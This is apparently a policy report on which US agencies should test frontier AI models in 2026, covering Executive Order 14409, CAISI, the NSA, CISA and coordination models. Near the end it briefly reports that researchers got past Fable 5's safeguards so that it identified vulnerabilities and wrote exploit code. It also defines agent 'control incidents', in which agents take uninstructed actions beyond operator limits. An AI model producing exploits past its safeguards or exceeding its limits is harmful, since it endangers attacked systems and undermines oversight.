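The NSA studies how foreign governments break into networks and helps defend the most sensitive American ones. A tester with that knowledge can judge whether a model's new attack method would work against an important system, while an outside laboratory has to guess from a simulation. The NSA also has secure facilities and cleared staff. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wants CAISI to resume publishing, still praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise and resources" in a letter released by his office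 (2026).

The agency also has hands-on experience with frontier models. Mitchell, citing Axios, notes that it was using Mythos in April, even though the Pentagon had labelled the model's developer a supply-chain risk. Its budget and the number of people it assigns to evaluation are secret. Its expertise is also uneven for a general tester, since a signals intelligence agency is not especially qualified to judge whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

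An intelligence agency would have a conflict of interest as a tester. A civilian tester would normally report a newly found flaw to the software's maker, but an intelligence agency may want to keep some flaws to use against foreign targets. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals and businesses in many countries, used an exploit that, according to Microsoft, was stolen from the NSA. Officials from several agencies decide together, in secret, whether to disclose such flaws, and they would have many more of these decisions to make if AI models found large numbers of new flaws.

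AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that developers might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. A developer with that fear has an incentive to show the NSA as little as the voluntary framework permits.

### CISA after the cuts

CISA has the most direct relationship with the organisations that a powerful hacking model would endanger, such as water utilities and hospitals. Under the June order it helps the NSA and the Treasury develop the classified benchmark, so it already has a part in deciding what counts as dangerous. Normally it would also advise the White House on how attackers' methods are changing and what industry can do about them.

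CISA has far fewer people for this work than it had two years ago. It had 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 at a count given in Congress during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. That 28% fall is close to the "one-third" that lawmakers usually cite. During the shutdown, only about 40% of the workforce could legally keep working. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* reports that the earlier cuts affected members of CISA's red team, who test defences by attacking them. Their skills are close to the ones a model tester needs.

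Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) also reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and was not among the agencies that got early access to Mythos. An industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". A person familiar with the President's thinking attributed the neglect to Trump's anger at Chris Krebs, the former CISA director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Axios adds that some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts.

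The administration's budget for the next fiscal year proposed cutting as much as $707 million and 766 full-time posts from CISA, but the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire more than 300 people. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that rebuilding the agency would take about 12 months, possibly longer, once the Senate confirmed a director, according to a letter from Representative Walkinshaw's office (2026). Trump has since nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. Even if the Senate confirms him early in 2027, the rebuilding would not finish until 2028 by Mullin's estimate.

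CISA is also missing from the task force that Trump announced in October. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, calls it "nowhere to be seen", although one of the group's jobs is to coordinate with critical infrastructure organisations, which is much of CISA's own work. For now CISA is better placed to use test results than to produce them. It can tell a utility which flaws to repair first, which gives the utility most of the benefit of a model evaluation, whoever ran it.

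### The Treasury and the White House offices

The Treasury's influence over AI policy comes mainly from its secretary, Scott Bessent. He does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but Amazon went to him with its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Sources told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted him as a sober figure. The Treasury also has a stake in the test results because banks are obvious targets for an automated attack.

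Those are good reasons to involve the department in deciding how urgently to respond, but not to put a testing laboratory there. The department would have to recruit AI evaluators from scratch, in competition with CAISI and the NSA. Its testers might also learn much more about attacks on payment systems than about biological weapons or attacks on hospitals.

The White House offices can settle disputes that a small centre in Commerce cannot. In June, Cairncross and Fall were each holding technical meetings in Washington, and a dispute between Cairncross and Bessent was deepening. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Huston said the two were working closely together.

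The offices lack a stable body of specialists. By June, David Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were about to leave. A new president usually replaces most senior White House staff, whereas a laboratory needs people who remember how they ran last year's tests. The offices would also face competing pressures from within the same building. Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and innovation, whichever agency ran it, and officials who have to weigh that argument should probably not also grade the tests.

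### Energy and the nuclear laboratories

The Energy Department has by far the largest scientific workforce of the civilian candidates. Its ten Office of Science laboratories have 28,445 staff and an operating budget of $9.8 billion, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*. These figures exclude the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The ten laboratories' budget is 980 times CAISI's appropriation. The department also directs the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research, which has more than 70 partners and $2.5 billion in committed AI tools and computing.

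The Department of Energy is hard to replace for testing nuclear risks. Testers need to know which of a model's answers are right to judge whether it could help someone build a nuclear bomb, and the correct answers are often secret. Anthropic says it has worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to assess its models for this risk, and the two later built a filter to detect worrying nuclear questions. In biology, the department's Los Alamos laboratory and OpenAI announced a project in 2024 to study how AI models might help people with laboratory work. Each project involved a single developer, and the public knows much less about the results than about CAISI's published assessments.

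Most of the laboratories' AI work serves purposes other than model testing. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the substantial AI programmes at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley aim to speed up scientific discovery. Moving even a few dozen people to model testing would greatly expand the testing programme with little effect on the department. The move would need a clear instruction and its own budget, or the evaluators would probably return to their laboratories' main projects. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its own partners' products.

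### A civilian tester or a security agency

People who favour a civilian tester argue first that it can publish its findings. When CAISI could publish freely, researchers could examine its methods, and a business could read about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models before installing them. Budd argues that published findings strengthen the American companies and researchers who build models and tests. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

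Another argument for CAISI is that developers trust it. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June that called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. Developers that trust a tester may give it more access, including to versions of their models without safeguards. But companies may trust CAISI partly because it cannot delay their products, so they have little to fear from it.

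Foreign governments may also find a standards body easier to work with than a spy agency. CAISI has an agreement with the British institute to share research and testing, and the two could publish the Kimi K3 results together within a week of the model's release. This advantage matters less for Britain, because the NSA and GCHQ have shared intelligence for decades, than for countries without such close intelligence ties to the US. Companies in those countries may buy American models, and their governments would want some evidence about those models.

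The case for a security agency is its knowledge and authority. A civilian evaluator can report that a model broke into a simulated company network, but the NSA may know whether the same method would work against a particular foreign or American system. It can also compare the flaws a model finds with those that foreign intelligence services are already using. Companies and Cabinet secretaries also pay attention when the NSA Director tells them a model is dangerous. CAISI's experience in June shows how easily officials can ignore good technical work from a junior office.

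However, other agencies can share much of this knowledge with CAISI. CAISI's agreements already provide for classified testing, and cleared staff from other agencies can join its evaluations. The NSA could write the most sensitive cyber tasks and the Energy Department the nuclear ones, while CAISI ran the rest, combined the results and published a version without secrets. Budd's request that the two agencies work together resembles this arrangement. Making the NSA open would be harder, because secrecy protects its sources and its main work.

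Giving the testing to a civilian agency does little by itself to keep the results public. CAISI was a civilian body throughout 2026, and the White House still stopped most of its reports. A law requiring the tester to publish a summary of each evaluation by a deadline, with a narrow exception for classified details, would do more for openness than moving the work between departments. If an intelligence agency did the testing, lawmakers would probably write that exception so broadly that little would be published.

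### Other homes for the work

Congress could take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving the centre into another Commerce office or making it a standalone agency within the department. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would make the move directly and authorise $100 million. A separate office would have its own budget line and a leader with direct access to the secretary. But it would lose some of the protection that NIST's reputation for neutral measurement provides when a result embarrasses someone powerful.

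CAISI would remain in the Commerce Department, whose purpose is economic growth. Commerce opened a National AI Center in San Francisco in March to support exports of American AI, and by July the centre was also helping AI companies work with federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. The commerce secretary would then be responsible for both promoting a company's models abroad and judging whether they were safe to release. But Commerce can also use its export powers to restrict a model, which could discourage companies from showing CAISI alarming results.

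Some members of the House science committee have discussed a larger move, to the Energy, State or Defense Department. Energy has computing and nuclear expertise, State has experience negotiating with other governments, and Defense has knowledge of military uses. Each would also have conflicts of interest. A tester in the Defense Department, for example, would answer to Pete Hegseth, who has been openly hostile to Anthropic, one of the main companies whose models it would test.

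The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which a university or nonprofit would run under a long-term agreement with a federal department. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, run by Caltech, works this way. CAISI would oversee the centre's work. The centre could pay closer to industry rates and let its researchers publish. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As an example of a larger centre, the federation cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million.

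Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to create, counting from the first announcement, and Commerce would first have to show that no existing centre could meet the need. A leading laboratory that releases a frontier model every 49 days would release about eleven more before the new centre opened. The proposal also acknowledges past problems with such centres, including missions that expanded beyond their original purpose and departments that managed them too closely. A new centre is therefore better suited to easing the shortage of expertise over the next decade than to testing models that are about to be released.

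Private evaluators are available sooner. Under the Great American AI Act, a relocated CAISI would license and supervise independent organisations that audit frontier developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Private firms can pay competitive salaries and hire more staff when several companies release models at once. They can also publicly disagree with a developer, as Irregular did over how well Astra could attack hardened systems.

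But an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient, so the government would need enough expertise to notice lenient audits. A supervisor could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, or assign auditors to companies instead of letting the companies choose. Both would require a stronger CAISI than today's, though it might not have to test every model itself. Private auditors would still need government help with tests involving nuclear secrets and the most sensitive cyber targets, because few of their employees would have the necessary clearances.

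## How the 2026 executive order divides the authority

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 divides responsibility for testing frontier models among federal agencies. Three departments build the tests together, and the NSA Director decides what counts as a covered model. Several other officials have a right to give advice, including the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

### Who does what under section 3

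The order gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War (the order's name for Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days from June 2 to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could work with the government. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

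A different group of officials decides what is covered. Their roles under the Federal Register text are as follows.

| Official | Building the benchmark and framework | Determining what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Joint lead | No named role |
| NSA Director | Joint lead, on behalf of the Secretary of War | Decides |
| CISA Director | Joint lead, on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security | Adviser |
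| National Cyber Director | Adviser, on behalf of the chief of staff | Adviser |
| President's science adviser | Adviser | Adviser |
| Commerce Secretary and NIST Director | Adviser | No named role |
| Other Defense Department officials | No named role | Advisers, where appropriate |

The Treasury helps build the benchmark but has no named role in applying it, even though worry about banks was one of the main reasons for the order. NIST, and therefore CAISI, can comment on the test's design but has no right to comment on particular results. The NSA Director may still ask for their views.

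The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA Director determines. The order directs the three departments to "determine the threshold" for a covered model, and the next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read strictly, this means the Director sets the threshold, but it leaves open who decides whether a given model meets it. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, takes it to mean that the NSA has the final say over which models meet the threshold. The two readings usually lead to the same result, because few people outside the NSA could check a score on a secret benchmark. The results would differ if a model scored just below the threshold and CISA wanted to cover it anyway.

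The decision also affects other departments' work under section 2. CISA has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Both depend on developers and the NSA to identify the most dangerous models early.

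### What "through", "consultation" and "coordination" require

The order does not define the phrases that connect these officials, but people who draft and carry out executive orders generally understand those phrases similarly.

In the order, "through" identifies the official who does the work on behalf of a superior. When the Secretary of War acts through the NSA Director, the duty belongs to the secretary, who can give the director instructions. The sentence on the determination names only the NSA Director, so the order assigns the judgement to him, although he still works for the secretary. "Through" also gives National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross more influence than his office normally has, because he acts on behalf of chief of staff Susie Wiles while the departments build the benchmark.

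"In consultation with" means that an official must ask for another's views and consider them before deciding, but does not have to agree. Suppose the CISA Director thinks a model should be covered because it can disable the controls of a water-treatment plant, and the NSA Director thinks the danger is slight. The NSA Director must consider the CISA Director's view but can still leave the model uncovered, and the order does not require an explanation.

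"In coordination with" suggests a closer working relationship, in which agencies share drafts and try to make their actions fit together, though how much closer depends on custom. The Defense Department's dictionary of military terms describes a "coordinating authority" as someone who can require others to consult but cannot compel them to agree. Section 3 uses "in coordination with" only for unnamed "other agencies, as appropriate", so the Energy Department could contribute nuclear expertise but would not be entitled to.

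Commerce and CISA cannot block a determination, because the order never uses the stronger phrase "with the concurrence of", which would give them a veto. The order assigns the job of building the benchmark to all three lead departments and puts none of them in charge. If the Treasury wanted a test of attacks on payment systems and the NSA thought it a waste of time, neither could overrule the other.

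### What the order leaves out

A disagreement like that would presumably go to the chief of staff or the President, but the order has no procedure for referring it to them. It sets no deadline for the referral and no rule for what happens in the meantime. Since nobody can sue to enforce the order, an official whom the NSA ignored could only complain within the executive branch.

The order gives developers no way to appeal. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can ask the agency to reconsider, but the order doesn't entitle it to see the evidence, present its own tests or take its case to a different official. Outsiders also have no way to object that the NSA has wrongly left a model out. Such a mistake might matter a great deal to a hospital system, but the developer would have little reason to correct it.

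The order's 30-day limit applies to the period before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, like many press accounts, instead describes it as access 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners then have the model before the public gets it. If they needed 60 days to repair their systems, the whole process would take about three months. The order also sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered.

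Being chosen as a trusted partner could be worth a lot of money, because a security company with early access to a model like Mythos can find flaws in its customers' systems before its competitors can. Before the order, developers chose their partners themselves, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic announced another 150 organisations with access to Mythos on the day Trump signed it. Now developers and the government are to choose together, with no published criteria and no named official to make the government's choice. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two law professors, warn in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that this gives officials a way "to pick winners and losers", though they think the cyber threat is serious enough to justify the risk.

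The order sets no penalty for staying out of the new process. It also does not explain how that process fits with developers' existing testing agreements with CAISI. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* noted of the May draft that those companies might also have to go through a separate classified process. Because the order describes access for "the Federal Government" without naming an agency, a developer could plausibly ask whether a model it has already given CAISI counts.

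### The signing that Trump cancelled

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. As in the final order, the NSA would have run classified evaluations and the Treasury would have organised information sharing with companies, CyberScoop reported. Axios saw a draft on May 20 and found it unclear which parts of the government would take part in the voluntary framework (*Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, 2026).

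Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, had called Trump that morning. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that officials had thought Sacks supported the order, but he had begun raising doubts the night before. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also spoke to Trump around that time. Musk denied persuading him to cancel and said he still didn't know what was in the order.

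Sacks objected because he feared that officials could later make a voluntary review compulsory, that it would slow American developers, and that China would benefit. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. At its usual pace, a leading laboratory could have its next model ready before the review of the last one ended. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month span in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would be testing about six models at once with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window.

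Some companies also doubted the division of work. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that a technology industry source asked why the Treasury should lead on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, work that CISA and NIST normally led. The same source wondered whether a long exclusive review would stop companies from giving a model to allied governments to test.

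Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order because he worried that AI-driven cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to Mint. He and Wiles had not expected the cancellation and were unhappy about it because a White House team had spent months negotiating. WIRED adds that Bessent hoped to discuss a similar framework with China but could not begin until the US government had settled its own policy.

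The dispute had more than two sides. A White House official quoted by TechCentral.ie said that Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the order didn't go far enough, and that Cairncross was "stuck in the middle", trying to satisfy industry while protecting the government. Outside the administration, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing. Several large AI companies told the White House that their models were getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever.

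### Thirty days and a place for the Commerce Secretary

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal over the following week and a half. Trump approved it on the evening of Monday, June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed the order in private that day.

The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes between the May draft and the final order. The window fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The draft had also told the lead departments to consult the Director of NIST, whereas the final order tells them to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director. The order treats the NSA and CISA the same way, so this change may only have corrected protocol. It means that NIST's scientists advise on the benchmark as subordinates of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but it gives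 Commerce no part in the determination.

Accounts differ on who won. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the window, keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. WIRED calls the signing a victory for Wiles. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thinks Sacks won a battle over the delay but "lost the war" when Trump signed practically the same document.

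The leaked draft supports Cooksey on the main point. As Frazier and Rozenshtein quote it, the May version was already voluntary and contained the same licensing clause, word for word. Sacks may have secured both earlier in the negotiations, but his call on May 21 did not produce them. The call did cut the review to a third of its earlier length, which is a real gain for developers. The NSA Director's authority did not change, and most of the reported objections were about time, compulsion and the Treasury.

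### The framework completed in August

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete, and the administration had arranged to discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Those companies presumably learned more about it than hospitals, smaller developers or the public have.

The text was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner also asked who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a concern industry had raised in May. If the framework made a developer wait until the American review ended before sharing a model, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose up to a month of testing time.

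The framework may well fill some of the gaps in the order, for example by naming an office to receive models, setting a date for the NSA's answer or listing the qualities of a trusted partner. Officials and companies that have a copy can follow an unpublished rule, but smaller developers cannot plan around it, and outsiders cannot tell when officials depart from it.

The same agencies can publish joint work. On October 16, CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA issued ten recommended practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The definition does not primarily cover attacks that an agent carries out because someone tricked it with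 hidden instructions. The agencies have very different habits of secrecy and had to negotiate the wording closely. However, the document is about incidents, and developers cannot use it to work out whether a model is covered.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump added a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

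The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- technical and operational controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

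This covers more subjects than the June order. The controls should address biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones, and should stop models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. They also apply during training, when an order built around a release date does little. But each company monitors itself and hires its own auditor. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the text has no penalties and no rule about who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

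Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the December 3 meeting, the companies also promised to form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

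### The Super Intelligence Force and the power to designate

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and Hegseth among the other members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

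*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began its 120 days. Its report is therefore due on February 12, about a week and a half later than if the period had begun with Trump's announcement. The Force has asked the President's council of science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. Its own report is to cover subjects including standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

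Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The group warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, although its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require such notices.

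None of this transfers the power to designate covered models, which Executive Order 14409 still gives to the NSA Director. The Force's reported tasks do not include choosing them. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but is not among the officials the NSA Director must consult. Hegseth is the NSA Director's superior in the Defense Department. Cairncross has a right to be consulted, and Michael could qualify as one of the "other representatives" of his department. The NSA Director could therefore ask several people for the White House's view on a difficult case.

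The Force shifts influence away from some of the departments in section 3, since none of its four leaders comes from the Treasury, Commerce or Homeland Security. It could also recommend a different arrangement. According to MeriTalk, Kupor said in October that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, and suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify the results. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In finance, such bodies write and enforce rules for their members while a federal agency supervises them. If AI had a similar body, someone would still have to decide which models its strictest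 rules covered.

### How the foreign-investment committee shares a decision

The federal government has divided authority over difficult technical decisions before. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. President Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975. In 1988, Congress gave the President power to block deals, and it later wrote the committee into law.

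The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS, whose other voting members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Energy and Commerce. For each deal, the Treasury names a lead agency with relevant knowledge, such as Defense for a maker of missile parts. The committee has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, which can be extended by 15 days in extraordinary cases. If it wants to stop the deal or cannot agree, it refers the matter to the President, who has 15 days to decide.

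Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel tested the escalation rule. The committee told President Biden in December 2024 that its members could not agree, and he blocked the purchase eleven days later. Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal, with conditions, in June 2025. The procedure made clear who had to decide and when, though the decision was still political. Under the 2026 order, three departments could disagree about a benchmark for months without anyone having to tell the President.

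The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat from each deal for CFIUS but has no vote, and the law gives him no policy role on the committee beyond that analysis. This is meant to keep an agency from shaping its assessment to suit the outcome it wants. Under the June order, by contrast, the head of an intelligence agency both helps design the test and makes the determination. A CFIUS for AI might have the NSA report what a model can do and a committee with a civilian chair decide whether to cover it.

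Most companies can choose whether to notify CFIUS of a deal, but they have strong reasons to do so. Once the committee clears a deal, the government will generally not reopen it. If the companies don't notify the committee, it can investigate years later and the President can order a sale. ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without notifying the committee, and in 2020 Trump ordered it to give up the American business it had built on that purchase. The June order's voluntary scheme offers developers no comparable protection for taking part.

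The model has weaknesses. Companies facing a deadline they cannot meet often withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. The committee works in secret. Courts cannot review the President's findings, but they can require a fair procedure. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A similar rule would let a developer challenge a mistake in an NSA assessment without learning the secret tasks.

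Time is the largest difference. A full CFIUS case can take 120 days, and a leading laboratory would have released two more models by then. An AI committee could use the same structure with much shorter periods, perhaps ten days for the agencies and three for the President, but only if the staff had done most of the testing before those periods began.

### Dividing the work as in biotechnology

In 1986 the White House science office took another approach to genetic engineering. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided products among three agencies according to their use, without creating a new agency or asking Congress for a new law. The Agriculture Department regulated plants that might act as pests, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides and certain microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration regulated food and medicines. If a product fell under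 more than one agency, the framework called for a lead agency and coordinated reviews.

Each agency could rely on staff who already understood the danger and on laws that already gave it power. But many products don't fit into one category. A corn plant that makes its own insecticide concerns all three agencies, and a gap between their decisions caused trouble with one variety, StarLink. The Environmental Protection Agency approved it in 1998 only for animal feed and industrial use, because of concern about allergies. This limited approval was of little value because farmers and grain mills could not keep the uses apart. In 2000 StarLink turned up in taco shells, and food companies had to recall their products.

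New products also fit poorly into the old categories. The Food and Drug Administration regulated a fast-growing salmon by treating its added DNA as an animal drug, and approved it in 2015 after about two decades. The agency also handled mosquitoes engineered to reduce mosquito populations until 2017, when the government decided that they were pesticides and should be regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency.

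An AI version of the 1986 framework might send cyber tests to the NSA, nuclear tests to the Energy Department and biological tests to a health agency. This division suits evaluating models better than designating them. A general-purpose model has all these uses, so almost every frontier model would go to every agency, and one agency would still need to combine the results. A model with moderate abilities in both hacking and biology might fall below each agency's threshold and still be dangerous in the hands of someone who used both. The 1986 framework also rested on statutes that let its agencies refuse a product, and the June order cannot supply that authority.

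### Which coordination tools work

Law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi examined problems of this kind in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2012). They recommend choosing tools that make agencies take account of each other, and judging those tools by cost, results and accountability. They do not think merging agencies is usually the best solution. Congress has political reasons for dividing authority, overlapping agencies can bring different expertise and check one another, and a merger may only move the disagreement inside one department.

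Consultation is the least demanding tool, and its value depends on how the official must respond to the advice. If he can ignore an objection without responding, consultation takes little effort and is often pointless. It has more effect when he must answer in writing, or must accept the advice unless he can explain why not. Federal law on hydroelectric dams works roughly this way. The energy regulator must adopt the recommendations of fish and wildlife agencies or publish its reasons for rejecting them. A veto gives the adviser still more influence, but it causes delay and sometimes deadlock.

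The NSA Director's duty to consult is at the weak end of this range. Requiring the Director to answer CISA's objections in writing within a few days would strengthen it without giving CISA a veto. The exchange could stay classified and still be available to congressional committees, which would make a pattern of ignored warnings hard to hide.

Agencies can also sign agreements with one another, usually memoranda of understanding. These are quick to write and easy to change, which suits a field where tests go out of date within months. A memorandum between the NSA, CAISI and the Energy Department could settle who receives a model, who runs which tests and how soon flaws are reported to the Treasury's clearinghouse. But courts will rarely enforce these agreements, and a new agency head can let them lapse. Freeman and Rossi also want agencies to make them easier for the public to find, which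 an unpublished framework does not do.

Joint decisions take the most work. Freeman and Rossi's leading example is the 2010 rule on cars from the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates greenhouse gases, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets fuel-economy standards. The two agencies shared their technical analysis and issued matching standards under separate laws. Carmakers strongly wanted to avoid conflicting requirements, and the White House, where Freeman was then an adviser, pushed for a deal. That much effort makes sense for a threshold, which agencies might revise a few times a year, but the process would be too slow to repeat for each new model.

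Freeman and Rossi consider presidential supervision the most powerful tool. The President can demand that agencies cooperate and settle their disputes. The June order relies almost entirely on this supervision, since every disagreement the order doesn't provide for would end up in the White House. The cancelled signing in May shows the risk of relying on presidential supervision without a procedure. One telephone call undid months of negotiation because nothing required Sacks to raise his objections with the other officials first. CFIUS also relies on presidential authority, but it has a chair, a deadline and a duty to refer disputes its members cannot settle. Trump could add all three to section 3 by amending the order, without waiting for Congress.

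## How decisions were made in practice in 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers against two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline. Two weeks later, White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict a third model. The order's benchmark and framework were not due until August 1, so nobody could have designated a model as the order intended in June. The table compares what officials reportedly did with their roles under section 3 of the order.

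| Decision | Who reportedly made it | Role under section 3 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 12) | Commerce, after talks with White House and Treasury officials | Commerce Secretary advises on the benchmark only | Binding directive |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies (June 26) | Offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser | Both advise | Request |
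| End the limit on GPT-5.6 (July 7) | Unnamed officials, after CAISI's tests | NIST, which houses CAISI, advises on the benchmark only | "Green light", which the White House denies giving |
| Pause cryptography research (by early December) | NSA | Director decides what is covered; no role over research | Request |

### From release to export controls in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together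 spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Amazon researchers then found a narrower method. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

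Officials seem to have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, drawing on The Economist, reports that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, and that the company refused. Neither of Anthropic's public accounts mentions such a request.

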